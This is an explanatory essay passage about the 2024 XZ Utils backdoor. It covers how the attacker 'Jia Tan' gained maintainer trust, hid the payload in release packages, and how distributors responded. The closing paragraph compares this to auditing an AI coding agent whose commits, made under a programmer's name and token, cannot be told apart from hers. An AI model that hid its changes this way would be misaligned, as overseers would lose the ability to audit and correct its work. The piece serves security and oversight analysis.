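In March 2024, Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed that remote logins on a test system were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a set of compression programs that most Linux systems include. Someone had hidden a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 that let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected computers. Freund disclosed it on 29 March, before the two versions reached most stable Linux releases.

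The attacker was one of the project's maintainers, who used the name Jia Tan. They had started sending useful changes in 2021, when a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, was maintaining the programs. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to accept help. By 2023, Jia Tan could commit changes and publish releases.

Jia Tan committed the harmful code to Git disguised as test files, but the script that activated it was only in the published packages, so a reviewer who read every commit would have missed it. This is a good reason to treat publishing as a separate permission, as Apache does. Apache requires three votes for a release, which would have stopped a project with two maintainers from publishing unless it found somebody else to check the package.

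Linux distributors replaced the two versions with older ones within days. That dealt with the known backdoor but left open the question of what else Jia Tan had done. Debian, one of the largest distributors, returned to version 5.4.5, which dated from a time when Jia Tan was already a maintainer. A former Debian developer suggested going back to before Jia Tan's involvement, which covered at least 750 commits, but that would also have removed security fixes and functions that other programs had come to need. Collin reviewed the code and published a cleaned version two months after the discovery.

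Removing Jia Tan's commit rights took one decision, but withdrawing others' trust in Jia Tan meant reviewing everything they had contributed while trusted. Most of that work was probably sound, because that was how they had earned the rights. The earlier calculation about clean records applies here too, since two years of good changes are weak evidence about someone who is waiting for permission to publish.

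A company that discovers a fault in an agent it has used for a year would have a similar job, perhaps with many more commits to check. It would at least need a reliable list of the agent's commits. If the agent has been committing under the programmer's name and with her token, the company may have no way to tell the agent's changes from hers.
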